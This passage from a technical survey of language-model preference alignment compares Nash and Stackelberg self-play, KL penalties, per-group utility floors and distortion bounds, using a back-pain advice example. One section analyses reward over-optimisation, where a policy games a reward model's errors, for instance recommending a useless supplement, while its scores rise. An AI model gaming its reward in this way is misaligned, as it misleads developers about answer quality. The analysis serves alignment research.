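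Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers. After three rounds of self-play, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers in 79.5% of comparisons with the starting model and the starting model's in 9.6%. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1% of comparisons and tied in most. As with Nash learning, training against an opponent that never changed worked poorly. The results were less impressive in a broader test on Llama-3-8B, where the average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds. They chose safety because it is a single, well-defined quality, which makes it an odd test for a method designed for conflicting preferences.

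### Letting a second answer respond to the first

Pásztor and colleagues object that an equilibrium can require random answers. In their alternative, Stackelberg learning, a leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader's best choice is the answer that wins most often against its strongest reply, and the leader never needs to randomise. In the cycle with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, each answer loses to one other. A wins 40% of comparisons against the answer that beats it, B wins 35% and C wins 25%, so the leader gives A.

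The follower is useful when a user can ask for another try. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and the user's favourite answer is A. If each try is drawn independently from the one-third-each mixture, the user has a 56% chance of seeing A within two tries and a 70% chance within three. The follower instead gives the answer that beats the last one, which raises these chances to 67% and 100% without requiring any information about the user.

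One language model can act as both leader and follower, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it is the follower. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the leader won 50% of comparisons against Nash-MD, and the follower won 59%. The follower had the advantage of starting from a first draft, and a preference model judged the answers instead of people.

A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The leader reached 35.0% and the follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. On a test of following checkable instructions, such as a word limit, the leader scored 71.7% and the follower 61.9%. The follower's second attempt often broke a rule that the leader's first attempt had kept.

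### Evidence from 2026

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In theory the method converges to the minimax winner. The practical version is repeated DPO on pairs of answers chosen by their ratings. For each prompt, the model writes five answers, GPT-4o adds one and rates all six, and training uses pairs with clearly different ratings.

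Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge, so some of the gain may come from sounding like GPT-4o. Mistral's average answer also grew to more than five times its original length. Each result comes from one training run. In separate runs, Llama scored 43.9% with GPT-4o's own answers included and 37.0% without them, the same as ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, though the runs differed in other ways too.

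The study by Tsai and colleagues describes work from 2024 but came out later. They acknowledge that the practical method doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantee and that they didn't test preferences that form cycles. The study is therefore useful evidence that repeated training on a model's own answers works, but it provides little evidence about whether solving the game adds anything.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning from text to diffusion models, which generate images. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the field, still quotes the 2023 win rate of 59.8% over RLHF when describing Nash learning's results.

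### Group 2 gets nothing

In the back-pain example, blunt advice (A) wins every vote by 80 to 20 if everyone chooses without error, so the minimax winner always gives it. Group 2's utility is then 0, down from 0.38 under the reference policy, whereas worst-group training would give the group 0.64.

Even if group 1 made up only 51% of users, A would still win every vote and group 2 would still get nothing. This form of minimax protects a policy only against rival policies, so a minority can be outvoted and lose on every prompt.

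A KL penalty makes the result less extreme. With β = 0.2, the equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, and group 2 gets 0.13. Magnetic preference optimisation would undo this effect by repeatedly making the equilibrium the new reference policy and solving the game again. A's probability would rise to 0.95 after the second stage and 0.99 after the third.

Defenders of the minimax winner reply that it shares out satisfaction when opinion is more evenly divided. Swamy and colleagues argue that by randomising, a policy avoids leaving "a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy". This is a good argument when preferences form a cycle. Suppose there are three equal groups, and people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. Always giving A leaves the group that ranks it last with 0, while the even mixture gives every group 0.5 on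 average. The average over all users is 0.5 either way.

The argument would fail if groups 1 and 2 were opposed and each had half the users. Every pair of answers would then tie, so every policy would be a minimax winner, including one that always gives A. The objective would allow sharing without requiring it. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium would be the reference policy.

In Munos and colleagues' example of a near-even cycle, a tiny change in the size of the groups makes reward training switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the minimax winner barely changes. But this comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, reward training also barely changes the relative probabilities of two answers that the reward model scores almost equally.

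### Random answers and trained judges

People may not want randomised answers, even when the randomising is fair on average. Someone who asks about their back on three different days could get three different recommendations, and might reasonably conclude that the assistant doesn't know what it is talking about. Pásztor and colleagues note that randomness is a drawback where consistency and reliability are critical. A developer could randomly choose an answer type once per user instead of once per request. Each person would then get consistent advice, but some would get their least favourite kind every time.

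A second objection is that nobody has access to the population's true preferences. The theory assumes an oracle that gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. In the language-model experiments above, another model served as the oracle, and Pásztor and colleagues list the need for a representative preference model as one of the main limitations of their method. Like a reward model, a preference model reflects any gaps in its panel and averages over people, and a policy may learn to give answers that the model favors but people would not prefer.

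Self-play assumes that preferences are antisymmetric, and trained judges can violate this assumption. The language models mentioned earlier that favoured whichever answer came second do so, because swapping the order changes their verdict. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results restores antisymmetry, but doubles the number of comparisons. A judge's errors can also create preference cycles that no group of people has. If three answers are about equally good, small mistakes may make each one appear to lose to another, and the policy will then randomise because of these mistakes.

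## Changing the model as little as the preferences require

With either kind of minimax objective, the developer picks a goal and then uses a KL penalty to limit how far training moves the model toward it. In a minimal-intervention design, the developer instead starts from what each group must get and looks for the smallest change to the model that provides it.

### Why developers limit the change

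A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that a model has already given. Its scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from those answers.

Large changes can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, as when reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. In one test, a small network learned to classify both digits and clothing, then was trained further on digits alone. Its drop in performance on clothing followed the same curve against KL divergence whether the extra training was supervised or used reinforcement learning. Lambert gives an R² of 0.96 for the relationship. Both *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting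 than supervised fine-tuning.

A third problem is the loss of variety. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that people prefer 51% to 49%. A policy that maximises the reward with no penalty always gives the more popular answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this "preference collapse" harms groups with little preference data most.

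### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when a policy earns ever higher scores from a reward model while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human raters, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

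Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score changed by

d(a − b d) for best-of-n selection, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b. The researchers chose that formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

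Training reward models on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policies trained with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without one at the same KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

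Methods without a reward model can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

The 2022 curves were fitted to data, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact formula for the loss when the policy is the ideal solution of the penalised objective. An error in an answer's score multiplies that answer's probability, relative to correctly scored answers, by exp(error/β). An error of 0.4 makes an answer 7 times as likely when β = 0.2, 55 times as likely when β = 0.1 and almost 3,000 times as likely when β = 0.05.

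Suppose the reference policy in the back-pain example also recommends a useless supplement in one of every 1,000 answers. Everyone values this answer at 0, but the reward model was trained on no comparisons involving it and scores it at 1.5. It scores every other answer correctly, at its average utility.

| β | Average score from the reward model | True average utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
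| Reference policy | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.27 | 3.96 |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 6.90 |

The policy recommends the supplement 5% of the time at β = 0.2 and 65% of the time at β = 0.1. A developer watching only the reward model's score would see steady improvement.

Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the policy's true reward then approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, so if they were all trained on the same panel, it does not help a group that the panel left out.

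### Penalty, budget and requirement

Besides using a KL penalty, a developer can limit the change in two other ways:

- A KL budget: maximise the expected score while keeping the KL divergence at or below a limit K.
- A requirement met at least KL: minimise the KL divergence while giving every group g a utility of at least m_g.

A penalty and a budget lead to the same set of policies, because for every budget that restricts the policy, some penalty weight β gives the same solution. But doubling every score moves the policy further from the original model if β is fixed, and makes no difference if the budget is fixed.

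How large a budget the data can support is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in average quality is at most

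σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, a bigger budget can't raise this limit and gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. The useful budget therefore grows slowly with data, by about ln 100 = 4.6 nats for a hundred times as many comparisons. Similarly, if a group supplies 1% of the comparisons, a reward model trained only on that group's data supports a budget about 4.6 nats smaller than one trained on everyone's.

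Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln M (R² of 0.992 for the smallest model). Fits linear in M or √M were much worse, but one linear in ln M did almost as well, at 0.990. The experiment selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training policies, and no people judged the answers.

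### Deriving the smallest sufficient change

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) applied the idea of a requirement met at least KL to language models. It looks for the distribution closest to the pretrained model that has certain average properties, such as always being about sports and mentioning a female character half the time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the same design and gives avoiding catastrophic forgetting as the reason. Replacing those properties with a minimum utility, or floor, for each group gives

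minimise KL(π‖π_ref) subject to U_g(π) ≥ m_g for every group g.

Write u_g(y) for the utility of answer y to group g, and give each group a weight λ_g that is zero or positive. The solution has the form

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Σ λ_g u_g(y)) / Z,

where the sum runs over groups and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights must be such that every floor is met, and any group above its floor has a weight of zero.

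To check that no other policy does better, take any policy π that meets the floors. Taking the logarithm of π*/π_ref and averaging over π's answers gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π*) + Σ λ_g U_g(π) − ln Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and is zero only when π is π*. The second term is at least Σ λ_g m_g, because π meets every floor. For π* it equals Σ λ_g m_g, because only groups at their floors have positive weights. So π* has the lowest divergence of the policies that meet every floor.

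A developer can find the weights by starting them all at zero, then raising the weight of any group below its floor and lowering the weight of any group above its floor, but never below zero. In the back-pain example, let the floor be 0.5 for both groups. The reference policy gives group 1 a utility of 0.73, so group 1's weight stays at zero. Group 2 starts at 0.38. A weight of 0.5 raises its utility to 0.46, a weight of 1 raises it to 0.55, and a weight of 0.713 brings it to the floor. With that weight, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.365, 0.336 and 0.298. Group 1's utility falls to 0.63, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.043 nats.

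Higher floors quickly become more expensive:

| Floor for both groups | Weights on groups 1 and 2 | Probabilities of A, B, C | Utilities of groups 1 and 2 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 or lower | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 4.04, 4.96 | 0.17, 0.58, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.64 | no finite weights | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.92 |

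A group's weight is also the rate at which the KL divergence from the reference model grows as that group's minimum is raised. At a floor of 0.5, raising group 2's minimum by another 0.01 increases the divergence by about 0.007 nats. The sizes of the groups don't affect the result.

A KL budget limits how far the policy moves but doesn't protect any one group. If the developer used the same 0.043 nats to raise average utility, group 1 would get 0.82 and group 2 only 0.27.

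Modest floors also limit the harm from errors in the reward model. If the developer overestimates group 2's utility for some answer by 0.4, a weight of 0.713 makes that answer 1.33 times as likely relative to the others, while ordinary training with β = 0.2 makes it 7 times as likely. The floors are still only as reliable as the estimates of each group's utility, so a cautious developer would set them slightly higher than each group needs.

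### Training with floors

Published training methods with floors usually maximise a main reward and apply the floors to qualities such as safety. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) maximise helpfulness minus a KL penalty while keeping average safety above a threshold. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, they can train first for helpfulness and then for safety, using the policy from the first step as the reference policy for the second. Each step can use DPO. In their tests, this made Alpaca-7B more helpful and more harmless than an earlier method did by training for the two together.

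Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, allow any number of floors. Without the main reward, their objective reduces to the minimum-KL problem above. They point out that alternating between updates to the policy and the weights can make both oscillate, much as self-play can cycle, so the final model may be poor even if the average over training is good. To prevent this, they predict the next step and correct for it. They prove that the final policy converges to the solution when it can be any distribution over answers, and gets close to it when the policy is a neural network.

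### Adjusting the strength after training

Several methods change the answers without changing the model's parameters. The simplest helps to choose β. Trying ten values of β would normally mean training ten models, but Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that one is enough. In the formula for the trained policy, dividing β by a number s is the same as raising exp(r/β) to the power s. The policy for β/s is therefore proportional to

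π_ref(y)^(1−s) × π*(y)^s.

To approximate it, the developer runs both models at every token and takes a weighted sum of their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The trained model gets weight s and the reference model gets 1 − s. Setting s = 0 gives the reference model, s = 1 gives the trained model, and larger values extrapolate beyond the trained model. In the back-pain example, s = 0.5 turns the pooled policy for β = 0.2 (0.74, 0.24 and 0.02) into the one for β = 0.4 (0.64, 0.29 and 0.07).

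Liu and colleagues trained a model with β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts, then used this method to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the results were close to those of models retrained at each value. Some values below 0.1 did better, so the original β was too high. On another task, a model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented claims when s was close to zero and did well at s = 2, but at s = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer, so a developer may prefer to use the method to find a good β and then retrain once.

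This kind of adjustment can only move the model along a line between two policies. Pooled training leaves group 2 worse off than the reference policy does, and in the example so does every setting between the two. But if the pooled model is replaced with one trained for group 2 alone with β = 0.2, weights of 0.14 on that model and 0.86 on the reference model give exactly the minimum-KL policy for a floor of 0.5.

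### Good enough on some qualities, best on one

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people look for options that are good enough instead of the best on every count. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward while keeping the others above thresholds. At every token it does the following:

1. Take the ten most likely next tokens.
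2. For each one, sample possible continuations and estimate the reward that the finished answer would get on each quality.
3. Calculate a weight for each threshold, which is zero if the threshold is met with room to spare.
4. Reweight the ten tokens by their estimated rewards and choose the next one.

An exact calculation of the weights would take too long while a user waits, so the method uses a quadratic approximation.

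A small experiment supports the use of thresholds. One reward model scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless. In the main test, SITAlign had to match a baseline model on harmlessness at least half the time. It beat a method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the baseline's. The weighted-sum method was more harmless, as expected, because it kept optimising for harmlessness past the point where SITAlign would have stopped. SITAlign also did better in tests that paired helpfulness with humour and summary quality with faithfulness.

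In principle the thresholds could represent groups, but the experiments didn't test this. GPT-4 both helped to set the thresholds and judged the results. The method also takes a lot of computation to run, because it samples continuations for ten candidate tokens at every step.

### Minimally invasive steering

In the steering method of Entesari and colleagues, each adjustment to the model's internal state is a vector u, added just before the layer that produces the logits. The developer tunes these vectors separately for each prompt, by generating answers, scoring them and moving towards the better ones. Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the output, so penalising length would be a poor way to limit the change. The penalty is instead

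½ uᵀFu,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction of change. For a given position, the penalty equals half the variance of the changes in the logits, with tokens weighted by their original probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount costs nothing, because the probabilities stay the same. For small adjustments, the penalty is approximately the KL divergence.

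The researchers tested four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on open-ended questions, and three of them on programming problems. Steering had the highest average reward in six of the seven tests, though in one of these it only tied with best-of-n. On 100 questions, they also measured how far the smallest model had moved:

| Method | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally invasive steering | 9.60 | 47.5 |
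| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP, a rival steering method | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 answers | 8.89 | not measured |

The method is minimal only compared with other ways of steering. Under the bound given earlier for best-of-n selection, choosing the best of 256 answers shifts the output distribution by at most 4.6 nats, about a tenth of the smallest change from steering in the table. (The measures aren't identical, because the steering figures add up the changes along answers written by the original model.) On the open-ended questions, the same reward model guided the steering and graded the result, so the test couldn't detect over-optimisation.

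### Bias from the reference policy

Xiao and colleagues show that a small change from a biased starting point leaves most of the bias in place, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose people prefer X to Y by 60% to 40%, but the reference policy gives X only 10% of the time. With β = 1 and reward scores that match people's choices, training multiplies the odds of X by 1.5, so the model gives X 14% of the time. With β = 0.2 it gives X 46% of the time, or 88% if the reference policy had given both answers equally often. None of these figures matches the 60% of people who prefer X.

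Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that the model gives each answer in proportion to exp(r), regardless of the reference policy. Because almost every string of tokens is gibberish, they restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language. Much of the mismatch between the trained model's answers and the preferences implied by its reward model remained, although the KL divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

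Floors correct part of the problem, but rare answers tend to stay rare. Suppose the reference policy in the back-pain example gave a referral (C) only 1% of the time, and A and B in the same ratio as before. The smallest change that gives group 2 a utility of 0.5 is now 0.38 nats. It does this mostly by giving the balanced explanation (B) 73% of the time, while C, group 2's favourite answer, rises only to 6%.

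Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calculates the KL divergence needed to reverse a default between two options. If a model favours one option 90% of the time, making the two equally likely takes 0.51 nats. This rises to 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A uniform limit on KL divergence therefore makes the model's strongest defaults the hardest to change, whether they are good or bad.

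One response is to first fine-tune the reference policy on examples of the missing answers. Another is to keep the trained model close to the reference policy except where that policy's ranking of answers differs from the raters'. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (Jang, 2024) compares how likely the preferred and rejected answers in each pair are under the reference policy. Training keeps the model close to that policy where the preferred answer is already more likely, and almost removes this constraint where the rejected answer is much more likely. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.1% with MIPO and 25.1% with DPO, though the gap was only about three points with a second dataset. This approach makes sense if the raters are representative, but otherwise the model changes most where its rankings differ from those of an unrepresentative panel.

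The reference policy is not neutral, because earlier choices about pretraining text and demonstrations shaped it. A developer who keeps changes small is therefore mostly endorsing those choices.

### Setting floors that can all be met

Someone has to choose the floors, and a floor of 0.5 for everyone depends on the same uncertain scale as the worst-group objective. One way to avoid this is to require that preference training leave no group worse off than it was under the reference policy. This requirement compares each group only with itself, so adding a constant to a group's utilities or rescaling them doesn't change it.

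The reference policy meets such a floor by definition, so the developer needs another goal. In the example, maximising average utility with β = 0.2, while keeping group 2's utility at 0.38 or above, gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10. Group 1's utility rises from 0.73 to 0.77 and group 2's stays at 0.38. Without the floor, group 2's would fall to 0.17. The guarantee to group 2 doesn't depend on comparing utilities between groups, although the average still does. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy already treated a group badly.

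Floors are at least easy to publish and dispute, whereas few people could say what β = 0.2 means for them. This matters for companies that build on somebody else's model because, as Park points out, they can change their prompts but not the limits set by the vendor's training.

Floors can also be impossible to meet together. No policy in the example gives both groups more than 0.64, so with floors of 0.65 the weights would keep growing and training would never converge. The theory behind the constrained methods excludes this case by assuming that some policy exceeds every floor. Wachi and colleagues reasonably argue that this assumption is easy to satisfy for safety, because a model can refuse to answer anything risky, but there is no equivalent of a refusal for groups that want opposite things. A developer can first solve the worst-group problem, which gives the highest floor that all groups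 can share, and then set the floors below it. The developer can also cap the weights, which accepts a shortfall for some group instead of distorting the whole policy to avoid it.

### Large changes behind a small average

Developers usually report KL divergence as an average over prompts. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of question once in 1,000 times, and training makes it give that answer every time. The KL divergence on those questions is then 6.9 nats. If such questions make up one prompt in 1,000, the average rises by only 0.007 nats. Gao and colleagues noted more generally that small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

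Floors have the same problem when they apply to averages, as in the methods of Li and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues. A group can be above its floor overall because the model suits it on cooking and travel, yet get nothing it wants on medical questions. SITAlign avoids this by applying its thresholds to each prompt, but then a gain on one prompt can't make up for a loss on another. A developer can also set separate floors for sensitive topics, but this requires enough comparisons from every group on each topic. For the KL divergence itself, it helps to report the largest changes as well as the average, and to read the answers that produced them.

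Reading them is necessary because KL divergence doesn't depend on meaning. If a model uses two spellings of a word equally often, switching to only one of them produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. In the example, giving everyone with a bad back blunt advice to keep going to the gym produces the same divergence.

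## What each objective gives up

The designs in the last three sections each improve one quantity and worsen another. The table compares them in the back-pain example, without a KL penalty. In the last row, each group gets its own favourite answer, and the KL divergence is averaged over users.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
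| Reference policy | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Best average, also the minimax winner | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Worst-group | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Smallest change that gives both groups 0.5 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.043 |
| Best average that gives both groups 0.5 | 0.17, 0.83, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Separate answers | A for group 1, C for group 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

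Worst-group training and the smallest change both leave the average user slightly worse off than no preference training. Group 2 gains, but group 1, which is four times as large, loses.

The two policies with a floor of 0.5 treat group 2 identically. One gives group 1 an extra 0.12 but moves about 15 times as far from the reference policy. A developer who trusts the reward model would probably choose the one that moves farther.

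Blunt advice (A) has the best average and is also the minimax winner only because group 1 is so large. If group 1 made up 60% of users and nobody made mistakes, A would still win every vote, but the balanced explanation (B) would have the higher average, 0.66 compared with 0.60.

### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang) calculates how large this kind of loss can get, using a measure from voting theory called *distortion*. For one population, the loss is measured as the best average utility that any policy could achieve within the KL budget, divided by the average utility that the method delivers. In the 60% case, this ratio is 0.66/0.60 = 1.1. A method's distortion is the highest such ratio across all populations, reference policies and KL budgets, given unlimited comparisons. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

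The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same choice sharpness κ. In classical voting theory, where voters never make mistakes, distortion grows with the number of candidates. Gölz and colleagues show that random mistakes prevent this growth, because people make more mistakes when they care less about the choice. In the example, B has the higher average whenever group 1 makes up less than two-thirds of users. With error-free choices, A wins the vote once group 1 exceeds half of users, but with κ = 5 it needs about 59%. The vote therefore picks the worse answer when group 1 is between about 59% and two-thirds of users, rather than between half and two-thirds.

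If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with its advantage in utility, averaging the choices would reveal the difference in average utility exactly. The logistic curve bends, so some of this information is lost. To limit the loss, Gölz and colleagues sandwich the curve between straight lines. The curve is steepest where two answers are equally good, with a slope of κ/4. Its average slope between there and the largest possible advantage, 1, is σ(κ) − ½. With κ = 5 the two slopes are 1.25 and 0.49. For a person who values two answers at u(x) and u(y),

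P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (κ/4) u(x) − (σ(κ) − ½) u(y).

The curve lies below the steep line if x is the better answer and below the gentle line if y is better. Using the steep slope for x and the gentle slope for y covers both cases, since utilities are never negative.

Both terms on the right are linear in utility, so the inequality also holds for averages over people and over a policy's answers. Now let x come from the policy that Nash learning finds and y from the policy with the best average. Nash learning's policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival inside the KL budget, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging gives

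best average / Nash average ≤ (κ/4) / (σ(κ) − ½) = (κ/2)(1 + e^−κ)/(1 − e^−κ).

The factor is about 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.53 at κ = 5. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the factor is 2.34. The result also covers training with a KL penalty, if the benchmark is the best policy that moves no further from the reference policy than the trained policy does.

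No method that gets only one comparison per person can guarantee a better factor. Suppose κ = 5 and about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only somewhat more often than not, so every pair of answers splits 50:50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't show which one is special. If there are many answers, a method will almost always miss it and lose a factor of about 2.5. Several comparisons per person could in principle reveal the special answer, but the bound still applies to any method that, like pooled training and Nash learning, avoids answers that lose to all the others.

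Distortion doesn't measure how utility is shared. In the back-pain example, always giving A has the best possible ratio, 1, while group 2 gets nothing. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which comparisons can't determine. The worst-group policy has a ratio of 0.80/0.64 = 1.25, but adding 0.3 to everyone's utilities would lower it to 1.17.

### An exponential loss for pooled training

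With no limit on KL divergence, the distortion of pooled training is at most the square of the Nash factor, which is 6.4 at κ = 5. For large κ, the distortion is at least about κ, roughly twice the Nash factor. Gölz and colleagues prove that with a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in κ. The table shows their counterexample for κ = 5.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the majority (93.7%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
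| Utility for the minority (6.3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Win rate against Z | 4.8% | 6.9% | 50% |
| Probability in the reference policy | about half | about half | almost zero |

The loss arises in three steps:

1. The answers that raters compare include hundreds of versions of Z, so nearly every comparison involving X or Y is against Z. Both usually lose, but the minority's strong support gives Y slightly more wins.
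2. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although people would choose X over Y 69% of the time if asked directly.
3. The reference policy almost never gives Z, so a KL budget of 0.69 nats can't make Z common. It does allow the policy to give only X or only Y, and pooled training picks Y.

The best policy within the budget gives X, with an average utility of 0.19 instead of 0.06, a ratio of about 3. With κ = 10, the same construction gives a ratio of about 220. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares X with Y directly.

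Adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, a related weakness that Halpern and colleagues discuss. Language models often produce near-copies by wording the same answer in different ways. Gölz and colleagues show that pooled training's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of κ, if the developer also chooses the two answers in each pair jointly instead of drawing them independently.

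The counterexample is extreme, though, because it needs a reference policy that almost never gives Z, the answer that most raters saw and loved. If the policy gave Z once in 10,000 answers, the same KL budget could raise that rate to about 10%, and the ratio at κ = 5 would fall from 3 to about 1.3.

### The defence of pooled training

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al., ICML 2026) replies to the original paper, and Nika Haghtalab is an author of both. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference policy gives. It analyses pooled training with clipped rewards, which cuts off extreme scores before training the policy.

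Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability in the reference policy. In a typical range of KL strengths, distortion is of order κB, ignoring logarithmic factors. An answer that is 100 times too common in the comparisons requires B to be at least 4.6, and one that is 10,000 times too common requires at least 9.2, so even a large mismatch does only moderate damage. If the developer draws both answers in each pair from the reference policy, distortion is of order κ, which is the best possible growth rate, though the constant may be worse than Nash learning's. In its plain-language summary, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users have diverse preferences.

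This is a strong reply with respect to average utility. It narrows the objection from pooled training in general to a particular way of collecting data. OpenAI roughly met the condition when it had InstructGPT's raters judge the fine-tuned model's own answers. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers probably doesn't meet it.

However, the condition conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' remedy of showing raters deliberately varied answers. The varied answers make rare answers much more frequent in the comparisons than in the reference policy, which is the mismatch Oko and colleagues warn about. Fine-tuning the reference policy on the varied answers before preference training would reduce this mismatch.

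### Who gains from whose participation

An objective can achieve high average welfare while transferring a lot of welfare from some people to others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures these transfers by how each person's welfare would change if the developer left out one rater's data.

They describe answers by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's *impact*, ψ, is then a single vector that records how much of each feature its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. If θ_m holds person m's weights, that person's gain over random choice is θ_m · ψ. The effect on m of including rater n is

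Γ = θ_m · (ψ − ψ₋ₙ),

where ψ₋ₙ is the impact of a model trained without n.

The running example shows the same thing for whole groups. With β = 0.2, group 2's participation has the following effects:

| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only group 1 gives judgements | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Both groups, pooled training | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Both groups, worst-group training | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The objective determines how much a group gains by taking part and how much everyone else loses. Under pooled training, group 2's participation raises its own utility by 0.14 and lowers the utility of each member of group 1 by 0.09. Under worst-group training, group 2 gains 0.51 and group 1 loses 0.38.

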